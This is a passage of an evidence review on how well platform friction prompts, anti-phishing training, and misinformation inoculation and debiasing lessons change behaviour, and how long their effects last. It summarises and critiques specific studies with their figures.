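Katsaros and colleagues designed the prompt for people in a "hot state", who post in anger and regret it later, so they expected prompted users to delete fewer of their tweets afterwards. Deletions did not change. This is weak evidence against the idea that the pause worked by letting anger pass, because people deleted an average of 18 tweets each, for all sorts of reasons, and a small drop in regretted replies would be hard to detect.

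The prompt may also have changed how people wrote later replies. In the control group, 9,450 people wrote at least five replies that qualified for a prompt, compared with 8,232 (12.9% fewer) in the prompted group. The paper's discussion gives the difference as 20%, which does not match these counts. Katsaros and colleagues see the difference as a sustained change in behaviour.

That would make the prompt a form of training, but there are other explanations. The prompts continued throughout the experiment, so people may have written more carefully because they expected another one. Cancelling one insult may also have prevented a quarrel that would have led to more. And users who learned to put asterisks in swear words may have evaded the algorithm, which the researchers also used to count offensive replies. Twitter would have had to turn off the prompts and keep counting offensive replies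 to find out whether people had learned anything lasting.

### Warnings on unverified videos and COVID-19 links

TikTok's prompt makes people pause and also gives them information about the video. When fact-checkers cannot confirm a claim in a video, TikTok labels the video as unverified. Anyone who tries to share it sees a reminder of the label and must choose between "cancel" and "share anyway". In a test, TikTok (2021) found that viewers shared these videos 24% less often and that likes fell by 7%.

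Kristen Berman, whose consultancy Irrational Labs designed the prompt with TikTok, told Gizmodo that the question "Are you sure you want to share this video?" interrupts a heated emotional state. Likes also fell, even though the pause applied only to sharing, which suggests that the information in the label had an effect too. Sharing fell more than likes did. This suggests that the extra step added to the label's effect, although people may just be more careful about what they share than about what they like.

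The figures come from the company, and they do not show how many of the lost shares were of false videos. TikTok removes videos that fact-checkers have clearly debunked, so the prompt covers uncertain claims, some of which may be true.

Facebook tested a pop-up box that appeared whenever someone tried to share a link about COVID-19, true or false. It gave information about the website and pointed to Facebook's page of COVID-19 resources. In *Informative Integrity Frictions in Social Networks* (Garcia-Pueyo, Guthrie and colleagues, 2022), the company's researchers report that people cancelled 45.8% of these shares. But they pressed the "Go back" button in only 4.5% of cases. In the rest they clicked outside the box, which also cancelled the share. Some may have only wanted to close the box.

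Views of posts that fact-checkers had rated as misinformation were 5.25% lower in the group that saw the screen, while views overall were only 0.44% lower. For links about health, views of misinformation were 12.9% lower and views overall were 1.5% lower. The screen seems to have affected misinformation more, although it appeared on accurate links too. The information may have helped people spot bad sources. Or misinformation may depend more on sharing than other posts do, in which case an obstacle to sharing would reduce its views more even without the information.

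The effect is also surprising in this measure. The experiment seems to have compared what people in the two groups viewed, but a screen that stops someone from sharing should mainly change what her friends see. Garcia-Pueyo and colleagues therefore expect the full effect to be larger, but they did not measure it.

Both Facebook and Twitter found that people responded less as they saw the prompt more often, as they do with security warnings. Among Facebook users who saw the screen at least ten times, the cancellation rate fell by 25 percentage points between the first and tenth showings, and seemed to level off after about the fifth. Twitter users cancelled 11% of offensive replies at the first prompt and a smaller share at each later one. A short test, in which most people see a prompt once or twice, therefore probably overstates the prompt's effect on frequent users.

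### Friction with and without learning

A platform could use the pause to teach people something. Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues (2023) explored this idea in *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media*, using a computer simulation of 1,000 users who follow one another. Each user has a feed of 15 posts. On their turn, users are equally likely to write a new post or reshare one from their feed.

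Every post has a quality score and an engagement score, both between 0 and 1. The model draws the two scores independently, so an engaging post is no more likely than a dull one to be good. Users normally choose what to reshare by how engaging it is. If one post scores 0.8 for engagement and another scores 0.2, users are four times as likely to reshare the first.

The simulation adds friction by blocking a fraction of reshares. In one version, users also learn from the friction and afterwards sometimes choose posts by quality. Friction without learning reduced the number of reshares but did not raise the average quality of posts in users' feeds. When friction blocked 10% of reshares and users always applied what they had learned, average quality rose by more than a third, to about 0.47. When they applied it half the time, quality reached about 0.41. Blocking more reshares brought no further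 gain, and very high friction lowered quality because it kept users from sharing the good posts they had learned to recognise.

The result for friction alone follows from the model's assumption that friction blocks reshares at random, so it cannot favour good posts. Real people may use a pause to reconsider a post, as some Twitter users did with their replies. The simulation shows what friction would do if it only made sharing harder, and its result matches what happened to news outlets under the quote-tweet prompt.

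The finding that a little friction is enough also depends on the assumption that users learn permanently from a single encounter. With 10% friction, a user has a 5% chance of encountering it each time she acts, so after 60 actions about 95% of users have encountered it at least once. Adding more friction then makes little difference, because almost everyone has already learned from it. If the lesson faded, as the effect of a single accuracy prompt seems to, users would need to encounter the friction repeatedly.

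Jahn and colleagues propose showing short quizzes on a platform's rules, such as how it defines misinformation, at random when people try to share or like a post. Their simulation assumes that users learn to recognise quality from these quizzes, so it does not test whether they would. A field experiment was still the next step when a revised version of the paper came out in November 2025, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Small digital frictions can slow the spread of misinformation* (2025).

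### What platforms give up

Even a requirement aimed at a specific harm can stop legitimate posts. *The case against efficiency* (Garland, Bak-Coleman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, changed its form for reporting suspicious people in 2016. The new form asked about the person's behaviour, and users who described the person's appearance had to include details such as hair and clothing. They could not continue if they gave only a race. Nextdoor found that racial profiling fell by 75%, but people also abandoned 50% more reports, some of which may have concerned real crimes. The company never published the study, although former employees confirmed it to Garland and colleagues.

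Platforms also have a commercial reason to avoid friction, because their advertising income depends on people staying active. A prompt that lowers all sharing by 20% is expensive for them. Twitter mentioned that drop and the poor quality of the comments when it ended the quote-tweet prompt. The prompt on offensive replies should be easier for a company to accept, since people went on replying as much as before. But this kind of prompt needs an algorithm that can identify the bad posts, and rudeness is easier to detect from the text alone than falsehood.

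It is hard to tell which of these prompts people still see in 2026. Jahn and colleagues complain that outsiders have difficulty studying friction because platforms disclose little about how they test and introduce it. The quote-tweet prompt lasted only eight weeks. The figures for the other prompts on Twitter, TikTok, Facebook and Nextdoor come from tests the companies reported between 2016 and 2022, and the companies may not have kept the prompts that tested well.

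## How much does anti-phishing training change behaviour?

The training that most organisations use makes employees slightly less likely to click on phishing links. In a large randomized trial at a Californian hospital system, giving lessons to people who had clicked lowered the average click rate by 1.7 percentage points. Some studies report much larger gains, but most had no untrained group for comparison.

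### Annual courses and lessons after a click

Employers mostly train staff in two ways. One is an annual course, usually online and compulsory, with videos and quizzes on a range of security topics. It is supposed to teach everyone the basics of how attacks work and what to do about them. The other is embedded training, in which people who click on a simulated phishing email get a lesson on the warning signs. It rests on the idea that people learn best by doing and getting immediate feedback. The US Department of Health and Human Services recommends both for medium and large healthcare organisations, with simulated attacks every month.

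Everyone has to take the annual course, but it may come months before the next phishing email. An embedded lesson appears just after someone clicks on a simulated phishing email, when it should be most memorable, but people who don't click never see it.

### What a simulated campaign measures

Phishing simulation software records who clicked on the link and often who reported the email. Most studies count a click as a failure, although many people who click go no further. *Research Note—Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 campaigns at an American university. Staff clicked on the link in 12.5% of the emails, but in the campaigns that tracked password submissions, they submitted a password in response to only 3.0%.

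Some recorded clicks come from security software that opens links to check them. Holidays also affect the results, because employees who are away do not click.

The choice of lure matters far more than the training. In the hospital trial, switching from an email about enrolling for benefits to one about the vacation policy would raise the failure rate by 23 percentage points, more than 13 times the average effect of the lessons.

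The Phish Scale, from the US standards agency NIST, is meant to measure how hard a phishing email is to spot, based on how many warning signs it contains and how well it fits the recipient's normal work. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) tested the scale at an American financial technology company. Employees clicked on 7.0% of easy emails, 8.7% of medium ones and 15.0% of hard ones. The scale could help companies compare results from different months, but a control group that receives the same emails is more reliable.

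### The UC San Diego Health trial

UC San Diego Health ran such a comparison between January and October 2023, and Ho and colleagues analysed the results. The trial covered 19,789 full-time employees, including doctors, nurses and office staff. Each employee received one simulated phishing email in each of eight months, drawn from a set of ten. The order varied between employees, so one person could get an easy email in the same month that another got a hard one.

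The hospital randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups of about 3,950 people. Members of the control group who clicked saw only an error message that the page did not exist. In the other four groups, clicking led to a lesson. Two groups got a page of advice and two got an interactive exercise with questions. Within each pair, one group's lesson was general and the other's explained the email the person had just fallen for.

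The table shows how many people clicked on each email, with the four lesson groups averaged together.

| Subject of the email | Control group | Lesson groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Problem with login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Enrolment for benefits | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Shared document | 9.6% | 6.8% |
| Medical document on OneDrive | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| Document to sign | 11.1% | 10.0% |
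| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |
| Average of the ten emails | 13.8% | 12.0% |

The lessons seem to have had a real but small effect. After adjusting for the email, the month and each person's earlier failures, Ho and colleagues estimate that the odds of clicking were 9.5% lower in the lesson groups, with a margin of error from 5% to 14%. Among 1,000 employees who received an average email, about 138 would click without the lessons and about 120 with them.

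The average may hide a larger effect on the people who saw a lesson. Only 9.7% of employees clicked in the first month, so about nine in ten members of the lesson groups had seen no lesson when the second email arrived. By the end of the trial, 44% of employees had never clicked. But an employer has to judge the programme by its effect on the whole workforce, and people who have not clicked yet still need protection, since hundreds of employees avoided the first seven emails and then fell for the eighth.

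The trial also measured only the effect of adding lessons to the simulations. Everyone in the control group knew that the hospital ran simulations, received eight of them and saw a suspicious error page after each click. If this made them more careful, the whole programme may have a larger effect than 1.7 points. To measure that, the hospital would have needed another group that received no simulations until a final test.

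### No sign of a benefit from the annual course

Employees also took a compulsory annual security course, much of which covered phishing and similar tricks. They took it at different times of the year, so Ho and colleagues could compare people who had just finished it with people who had taken it long ago. On average, 84% of employees had taken the course within the past year when a simulated email arrived, and the rest had taken it earlier.

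People who had taken the course recently did not click less than those who had taken it longer ago. For every additional 30 days since the course, the odds of clicking were 0.2% lower, a tiny difference that could be due to chance (p = .06). If the course had taught people something that they gradually forgot, the odds should have risen with time.

This evidence is weaker than the comparison of lessons, because the hospital did not assign course dates at random and had no group that never took the course. A benefit that lasted for years would not appear in the results, since everyone would have it. Such a lasting benefit seems unlikely, because people forget much of what they learn about phishing within months, but the trial does not rule it out.

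### People who finished the lesson

More than three-quarters of visits to the embedded lessons lasted less than a minute. People closed the page immediately in 37% to 51% of cases, depending on the type of lesson, though software that blocks tracking may account for some of these. Volunteers in an early laboratory study, by contrast, spent 15 minutes on anti-phishing training.

Employees pressed the button at the end of only 24% of lessons. They do not seem to have grown tired of the lessons, because they finished 23% of those they saw for the first time and 24% of later ones. Ho and colleagues think it more likely that people had other work to do.

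The 19% reduction among people who had finished an interactive lesson is the most encouraging figure in the study, but it compares them with people who received such lessons and never finished one. Employees decided whether to finish, so this comparison was not randomized, and those who finished may have been more conscientious people who were already more careful with email.

Ho and colleagues argue against this explanation. If finishing a lesson were just a sign of conscientiousness, people who finished the pages of advice should also have done better. They did no better than people who left early, and each additional page someone finished was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking.

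The argument has some force, but different kinds of people may have finished the two kinds of lesson. Employees had to answer every question to finish an interactive lesson, whereas impatient ones could finish a page of advice without reading it, by scrolling down and pressing a button. Employees also had to click on several phishing emails to finish several lessons, so those who did were probably more easily fooled to begin with.

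The random assignment allows a fairer comparison of the two formats. Averaged over the ten emails, the four lesson groups had click rates between 11.9% and 12.2%, with no clear advantage for interactive lessons. A hospital that switched formats would therefore gain little unless it could also get more people to finish the lessons. People who finish interactive lessons may learn a good deal, but employees completed only 16% to 24% of them.

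### A programme that halved the failure rate

A year-long programme at 20 European companies looks much more successful. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) reports on more than 1,300 employees who received a simulated phishing email in most months of 2024. Anyone who clicked the link, downloaded an attachment or entered personal details had to complete a short lesson before returning to work. The failure rate fell from 8.5% in January to 2.8% in August and averaged 4.2% in the last three months.

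The programme may well have helped, but every employee was in it, so nobody knows what would have happened without it. Its 31 emails ranged in difficulty from two that fooled nobody to one that fooled 36% of recipients. The companies sent different emails to different groups in the same month, which should even out some of this variation. But Tóth and colleagues do not show that the mix was equally hard in January and December.

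The workforce also changed. August's low figure came when most staff were on holiday. When groups of new employees arrived, they made up less than 10% of the workforce but accounted for about a quarter of the failures. This may be because longer-serving staff had learned something, or because newcomers do not yet know what a normal company email looks like.

Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70% of people who failed once did not fail a second time. They conclude that people who failed once and took the lesson were 70% less likely to fail again, but this does not follow, because most people would not fail twice even if they learned nothing. Suppose everyone received ten emails and had a 5.1% chance (the average rate) of failing on each. About 41% of people would fail at least once, and 78% of those would fail exactly once, so the observed 70% is no evidence that the lesson worked.

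Ho and colleagues suspect that similar problems explain some of the older positive results. Several workplace studies found that failure rates fell over time, but these studies had no control group. Laboratory studies often compared trained and untrained people, but their volunteers had agreed to spend time on the training.

### A result that disappeared

At the financial technology company, the results changed as the study grew. *Does Phishing Training Work?* (Rozema and Davis, 2025), an early poster covering about 4,000 people, compared a lecture, a lecture followed by an interactive exercise, and no training. The exercise group reported phishing emails 37% more often than the untrained group. The poster listed "Training has an impact!" among its key findings.

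The full paper, which covered 12,511 employees, came to the opposite conclusion. Trained employees clicked on 10.5% of the emails, and untrained employees clicked on 9.8%. Trained employees reported 9.7% of the emails, and untrained employees reported 8.9%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and people who did the interactive exercise performed much like those who had only the lecture.

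This result is weaker evidence against the training than the size of the study suggests. The company allowed only 462 people to go untrained, so the click rate in that group has a margin of error of nearly 3 percentage points. By a rough calculation, the training could have changed the click rate by anywhere from a 2-point drop to a 3.5-point rise. That range easily includes an effect as small as the one at UC San Diego Health.

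There was also some sign that training helped people with hard emails but made them click more on easy ones. Rozema and Davis say this pattern was not statistically significant, but their p-value (.014) is below the usual .05 threshold. The pattern needs another test because the study had so few untrained people that the comparison at each level of difficulty was small.

Two older randomized trials also found no benefit. Ho and colleagues describe a 2014 study by Caputo and colleagues in which trained and untrained employees fell for simulated phishing emails at similar rates over three rounds. In a 2022 study by Lain and colleagues, about 14,000 employees received eight simulated phishing emails over 15 months, and those given embedded training fell for them more often than those without it. The training was a page of text with an optional exercise, much like the pages of advice at UC San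 Diego Health.

### Can a lesson make people click more?

Hydari and colleagues studied this possibility with the university's records, which cover 19,341 employees from 2016 to early 2020. After clicking on one simulated email and seeing the lesson, people clicked on the next email 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% after not clicking.

Most of this gap probably reflects differences between people. Someone who is always in a hurry will click more often than a cautious colleague, whatever either of them learns. It is hard to separate these lasting differences from any change that the click and the lesson caused.

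Comparing each person only with herself can mislead. Suppose a woman clicks on two of ten emails, at random. If we set aside one she clicked on, she clicked on one of the other nine (11%), but if we set aside one she ignored, she clicked on two of the other nine (22%). Each click seems to have made her more careful, although she hasn't changed. When Hydari and colleagues tried a method with this flaw, a click seemed to lower the chance of the next one by 8.8 percentage points.

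They then used statistical models that avoid this problem and adjust for people's past behaviour and the lasting differences between them. In these models, clicking and seeing the lesson raised the chance of clicking on the next email by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The low figure comes from a model that removes more of these differences. Hydari and colleagues suggest that employees may learn from a friendly page with no penalty that clicking is harmless.

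The records cannot show that the lesson itself did this, because everyone who clicked was sent to one. A person who clicked and then saw no lesson might have been even more likely to click again. The trial at UC San Diego Health did include such people, and its lesson groups clicked slightly less than the control group. Lessons therefore seem more likely to help a little on average than to do harm. The models may also not account for some lasting differences between people, so even 1.4 points could be too high.

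The same doubt applies to two further results at the university. Clicking on one email raised the chance of clicking on the next by 4.1 points if the two used entirely different kinds of persuasion, and by 11.1 points if they used the same kinds. People may be repeating a particular mistake, but the same pattern would appear if some had always been tempted by offers of money. The increase almost disappeared after lessons that discussed the emotions or mental shortcuts the email exploited and urged people to report such messages. However, the university did not choose these lessons at random, and they accompanied particular emails, mostly later ones. The lessons are worth testing in a proper trial.

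### How long people remember

The best evidence on memory comes from quizzes. In *An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time*, Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues (2020) followed a German public agency that required employees to attend a three-to-four-hour tutorial covering phishing among other topics. The researchers tested what employees remembered by showing them screenshots of ten phishing emails and ten legitimate ones. They tested different employees each time so that practice with the quiz would not improve the results.

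Employees were clearly better at telling phishing emails from legitimate ones right after the tutorial and four months later. At six and eight months, they were no longer clearly better than before it. *Phishing awareness and education*, another paper from the same research group (Berens, Dimitrova and colleagues), gives the detection rates. People recognised 62% of the phishing emails before the tutorial, 80% just after it and 71% after four months, when half of the gain had gone.

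The six-month limit is approximate because most of the groups had about 35 people, too few to detect a small remaining benefit. When Berens and colleagues gave students a similar course online, with exercises they had to pass, detection rose from 63% to 90% and was still 85% after five months. But only 16 students provided usable results at the end, and they had already seen the same screenshots twice.

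The students remembered how to spot some tricks better than others. After five months they still recognised every link to an address that had nothing to do with the supposed sender. Detection of small misspellings in an address, such as "vodafon.de", rose from 46% to 71% and then fell to 42%. People may keep following a simple rule, such as checking where a link leads, long after they stop examining each letter.

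A reminder can restore the ability to spot phishing. Six months after the tutorial, Reinheimer and colleagues gave some of the German employees a text, a shorter text, a video or an interactive example. Six months after that, those who got the video or the interactive example were still better at spotting phishing than untrained employees. The agency decided to send these two out every six months. This suggests that training once a year is too infrequent.

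These quizzes measure how well people spot phishing when they are looking for it. The screenshots even showed the address behind each link, so nobody had to think of checking it. If this skill protected people at work, the hospital's employees should have clicked less in the months after their annual course, but they did not. Either the course taught them very little, or they learned to recognise phishing but did not think of it while reading their email.

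### Is poor delivery to blame?

Defenders of training reply that these trials tested bad delivery and are weak evidence about training itself. They are partly right, because nobody can learn much from a page they close at once. Tóth and colleagues object that the lessons Lain and colleagues tested in 2022 were voluntary, so they made their own compulsory.

However, making training compulsory does not guarantee that people pay attention. The compulsory annual course at UC San Diego Health had no visible effect on clicking. Tóth and colleagues saw no clear short-term change after the two awareness sessions that the companies in their study held for all staff. Ho and colleagues also cite later research by Lain's group in which compulsory lessons worked no better than voluntary ones. That research also tested whether the lesson adds anything to a simple reminder.

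Pizzenti, Tipaldo and colleagues (2026), in *TrainShield*, argue that training has little effect because it usually takes place away from the situations where people make security decisions. When their browser extension detects a suspicious page or an attempt to send sensitive data, such as a credit card number, it interrupts the user with a short quiz or lesson that an AI model writes for that situation.

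The idea combines a warning with training, and unlike ordinary embedded training it can reach people before they do any harm. But Pizzenti and colleagues only asked users what they thought of the system and did not measure whether it made them safer. Some of the team worked for Ermes Cybersecurity. The researchers also accept false alarms as extra chances to learn, which seems risky given how people respond to frequent ones.

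Ho and colleagues accept that a very different kind of training, such as live teaching tailored to each person's mistakes, might work much better. It would also cost more. Even the German tutorial, at three to four hours for each of the agency's roughly 2,200 employees, would take about 7,700 working hours. Testing whether good delivery would solve the problem would require a trial in which employees complete the lessons, an untrained group receives the same emails, and researchers count clicks for months.

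Ho and colleagues think that, until then, most organisations would get more for their money from technical protection. A password manager, for example, fills in a password only on the website it belongs to, so it can protect an employee who has clicked a phishing link and believes the page is real.

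## How long do inoculation and debiasing lessons last?

Short lessons against misinformation lose much of their effect within days or weeks, though a quiz or reminder can preserve some of it for about a month. Training against errors of judgement seems to last longer, with some gains remaining after two or three months. Researchers have tested workplace phishing lessons by counting clicks, but they have mostly tested these other lessons by asking people to judge posts or solve problems, so there is much less evidence about how people behave outside such tasks.

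### How inoculation works

Suppose an inoculation lesson is about false dichotomies, which present two options as if there were no others. The warning is that people online will try to mislead the viewer this way, which should give her a reason to pay attention. The weakened example is too silly to fool her: "Either you give me the last slice of cake or you don't love me." The refutation is that there is a third option, since you can love someone and still keep the cake.

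A good test uses material the learner has not seen before, such as a headline claiming that we must either "improve our education system or deal with crime on the streets". If she notices that a government can do both, she has learned to recognise the technique rather than just remembering the cake example.

Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, used that headline to test one of five short videos about manipulation techniques that they made with Jigsaw, a unit of Google. The examples in the videos, including one from the cartoon *Family Guy*, are humorous and apolitical so that viewers don't become defensive.

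Older inoculation lessons usually dealt with a particular argument, which somebody had to anticipate. Teaching people to recognize manipulative techniques avoids this problem, because the same techniques appear in many different false stories. But a true story about a hospital can use very emotional language and a false one can sound calm, so someone who gets better at spotting emotional language does not necessarily get better at telling true from false.

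### Text, game and video over a month

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five preregistered experiments, with 11,759 Americans in total, on how long such lessons last.

In one experiment, a written lesson on climate change combined a message about the scientific consensus with an inoculation against a misleading petition, which suggests that scientists disagree about whether humans are warming the planet. Either the same day or about 8 or 29 days later, people read the petition and estimated what percentage of climate scientists believe in human-caused warming (the correct answer is 97%). Among those tested the same day, people who read only the petition lowered their estimates by 4.8 points, while people who read the lesson first raised theirs by 7.3 points.

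Another experiment used *Bad News*, an online game in which players learn six common techniques by spreading fake news. Players then rated the reliability of misleading posts. The other three experiments used a video about emotional language, and viewers then rated how manipulative posts were. A 30-second version worked about as well as a version nearly two minutes long.

Some people also received a booster about ten days after the lesson. They reread the text, played a five-minute version of the game or watched a second video. The table shows each effect in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual scores vary. An effect of 0.3 would put the average trained person ahead of about 62% of untrained people, compared with 50% if the lesson did nothing.

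| Lesson | Same day | 8–9 days | 29 days | 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| *Bad News* game | 0.78 | 0.24 (could be chance) | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Emotional-language video | 0.30 | Not tested | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The text's effect fell by about half in the first eight days and then faded more slowly. On the first day, the trained group's estimates were about 12 points higher than the untrained group's. After 29 days the gap was about 5 points, or 9 with a booster, although the difference between boosted and unboosted people could be due to chance.

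The text lesson also had the easiest test. It covered the same petition people read later and the same consensus they had to estimate, so they could do well by remembering a fact. People who played the game or watched the video had to apply a general idea to new posts.

Maertens and colleagues conclude that the game's effect faded faster than the others. It clearly shrank, but the evidence that it disappeared is weak. About 135 people per group completed the game experiment, fewer than the 220 the researchers had wanted. The game's effect after 9 days (0.24) was not statistically significant, while the video's similar effect after 29 days (0.23) was significant because that experiment was more than three times as large. The game's margin of error at 9 days runs from about zero to 0.50, which overlaps much of the range for the text.

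The video's result after a month is less impressive than it looks, because everyone in that experiment took the test right after the first video as well as at the end. An early test can help people remember what they learned. When people took the test only once, the effect stopped being statistically clear within two weeks. Maertens and colleagues therefore count the early test as a kind of booster. People who see the video as an advertisement normally get no such test. In their paper on the Twitter campaigns, Roozenbeek and colleagues cite research in which the same video's effect faded within 48 hours.

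Many people also dropped out, including 60% of those in the final video experiment. Dropout rates were similar across groups, so the comparison between them is probably fair. But people who complete three surveys in a month may remember a lesson better than most viewers would.

### Forgetting or losing motivation?

According to psychologist William McGuire's classical theory from the early 1960s, inoculation works partly by making people feel threatened, which motivates them to defend their beliefs. If motivation matters most, the effect should fade as the sense of threat fades, and another warning should restore it. If memory matters more, the effect should fade as people forget the lesson, and explaining the lesson again should work better than another warning.

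To compare these accounts, Maertens and colleagues tested people's memory with 12 questions about the lesson's content. They measured motivation by asking, for example, how much people agreed that thinking about misinformation motivated them to resist it. Across the three formats, memory predicted resistance better than motivation did. Repeating the text or playing the short game improved people's memory a month later but did not raise their motivation.

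The effects also faded as memories usually do, quickly at first and then more slowly. This contradicts an older idea that inoculation grows stronger over the first few days as the lesson sinks in.

In the final video experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people to different boosters. One group watched a video that repeated the warning, with emotional music, but explained nothing. Another watched a video that explained how emotional language misleads people, without the warning or the music. A third watched the original video again.

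| Booster | Gain in memory score (out of 12) | Effect on spotting manipulation after 29 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.23 |
| Warning only | 0.20 (could be chance) | 0.26 |
| Original video again | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| Explanation only | 0.54 | 0.44 |

The explanation worked best, as the memory account predicts. After a month, its effect was larger than the original video's on the first day. But the repeated video improved memory at least as much as the explanation and barely helped people spot manipulation, so memory of the lesson cannot fully explain the results. The memory test included details such as which example the video had used, so people may have remembered the video better without getting better at applying its advice.

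The experiment also cannot show what would happen if a booster motivated people, because the warning-only video left them no more motivated than before. Attentive people may score well on both the memory test and the headlines, which would make memory look more important than it is. Maertens and colleagues suggest that motivation helps people learn the lesson and memory determines how long it lasts.

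They also warn against taking the comparison with vaccines too literally, because inoculation against misinformation protects people less well and wears off sooner.

### Recognising manipulation and sharing less of it

In their 2022 paper, Roozenbeek and colleagues also tested two of their videos as YouTube ads. Nearly a million Americans watched at least 30 seconds of one. Within a day of watching (a median of 18.4 hours), some of them saw a headline and had to choose which manipulation technique it contained. A control group that hadn't seen a video answered the same questions. In total, 22,632 people answered.

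The videos improved recognition by about 5% on average. This effect was slightly smaller than the minimum the researchers had said in advance would interest them, and its reported size implies at most four or five extra correct answers per 100 people. At about five cents a view, each extra correct answer cost roughly a dollar.

Even this small gain is somewhat uncertain. People could skip the advertisement, so the viewers had chosen to keep watching, while the control group probably included many who would have skipped it. Every headline in the test contained a manipulation technique, so the results cannot show whether the videos also made people suspicious of harmless headlines.

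YouTube does not publish data on what individual users watch, so the researchers could not check whether anyone's behaviour changed. But their laboratory experiments suggest that what people share is harder to change than their ability to recognise manipulation. The video about false dichotomies improved recognition by 0.68 standard deviations but sharing intentions by only 0.22. For the emotional-language video, the figures were 0.49 and 0.21.

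In Twitter campaigns reported in 2025, Roozenbeek and colleagues tried to measure actual sharing. In September 2021 and September 2022, they used advertisements to show the emotional-language video to followers of people who had posted misinformation. A control group saw a video about how children learn. They expected people shown the first video to post less content expressing anger or fear and fewer links to unreliable news sites, but found no meaningful change. In the first campaign, about 0.47% of the tweets with links in each group led to an unreliable site.

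This is weak evidence against inoculation, because at most about 7.5% of the people whose tweets the researchers analysed had seen the video. The researchers gave Twitter a list of accounts, but to protect users' privacy, Twitter targeted only about 30% of them with the advertisements and added similar users. Only about a quarter of the targeted users saw the video, and nobody could tell which ones.

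If the video made viewers share 10% fewer unreliable links, a large effect compared with those of accuracy prompts, the average reduction across the whole group would be only 0.75%. Unreliable links would fall from 4.70 to about 4.67 per 1,000 tweets with links, a change that ordinary variation could easily hide. So the campaigns could have ruled out only an implausibly large effect.

A follow-up survey was meant to test whether viewers had at least become better at spotting manipulation, but it produced only 68 usable responses. The researchers also had to abandon a later campaign after the remaining money in their Twitter advertising account disappeared.

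Even a perfectly run campaign might change sharing only slightly. The video can reduce sharing only among people who share misinformation by mistake, and only if they learn the lesson and see a false post before forgetting what they learned. If half of all false shares were mistakes, half of the people making them learned the lesson and half of the posts reached them in time, sharing of misinformation could fall by at most an eighth. The lesson might still make people who never share anything less likely to believe what they read.

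One lesson seems to have changed behaviour for a week. Roozenbeek and colleagues describe a study by Lees and colleagues in which people retweeted less after taking a quiz about spotting online trolls. But they retweeted less of everything, so they may have become more cautious in general rather than better at avoiding misinformation.

### Training against biased judgement

Debiasing training tries to correct cognitive biases, which are common errors in reasoning. One is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Sceptics, including the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, have doubted whether such training works outside the classroom. They argue that people may correct a bias when prompted to, but not without a reminder.

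*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) tested two kinds of training, a 30-minute video and a computer game that took about an hour. In one of the games, players search for a missing neighbour, make decisions that reveal their biases, and then get personal feedback and practice questions. Each of the two experiments covered three biases and had just under 200 people at the final test. The table shows how far participants' bias scores fell.

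| Training | Fall straight afterwards | Fall at the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Game, first experiment | 46% | 35% after 8 weeks |
| Video, first experiment | 19% | 20% after 8 weeks |
| Game, second experiment | 32% | 24% after 12 weeks |
| Video, second experiment | 26% | 19% after 12 weeks |

The games kept about three-quarters of their effect for two or three months. The effects of games therefore don't have to fade quickly, although these games were longer than many inoculation lessons and the tests were different. Players also improved on forms of confirmation bias that the game had not covered, and this improvement lasted at least eight weeks.

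Neither experiment had an untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice taking the tests. The researchers used different questions each time, which should have reduced this problem. They randomly assigned people to the game or the video, so the comparison between the two is more reliable. The game worked better than the video in both experiments at first, but by 12 weeks its advantage in the second experiment could have been due to chance.

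In the first experiment, people who watched the video scored 69 out of 100 on a test of recognising and distinguishing biases, while those who played the game scored 59. Yet the players were less biased. Practice and feedback may have helped the players use what they knew.

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested whether the same training would affect a decision when nothing reminded people of it. They offered the missing-neighbour game to graduate business students in Paris. In a separate class, without being told of any connection to the game, the students had to decide whether a motor-racing team should enter a race, a case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. The story made racing look attractive, but students who compared two graphs could see that the engine would almost certainly fail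 in the cold.

In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, 58.8% of the 182 students who had already played the game chose to race, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who had not, a difference of 13 percentage points, or 19% in relative terms. The full paper gives the relative difference as 29%, which does not match its own figures, but the journal's online abstract gives 19%.

This is good evidence that training can work without a reminder, but it has several weaknesses. One is that the students chose their own training dates, so those who trained early may have been more careful to begin with. The early trainees did score higher on a test of reflective thinking, but the effect remained after adjusting for this. Among the 94 students who trained within three days of the exercise, 48% of those who trained before it chose to race, compared with 73% of those who trained after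 it. These students should have been more alike, so differences in carefulness are a less likely explanation for the effect.

The experiment provides weaker evidence of an effect after seven weeks than after several days. Fifty-seven students had trained between 43 and 52 days before the exercise, and 63.2% of them chose to race. Sellier and colleagues found no clear difference between them and students who had trained more recently. But the group was small, and by a rough calculation the 9-point gap between them and the untrained students could easily be chance.

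It is also unclear how much the students had learned. The review *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (2021) suggests that they may have picked up a narrow "trick", looking for evidence against an idea, instead of a broader resistance to confirmation bias. The trick could still be useful, and would have saved the racing team's engine, but one exercise cannot show how many other decisions it would improve.

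### What "durable" has meant in practice

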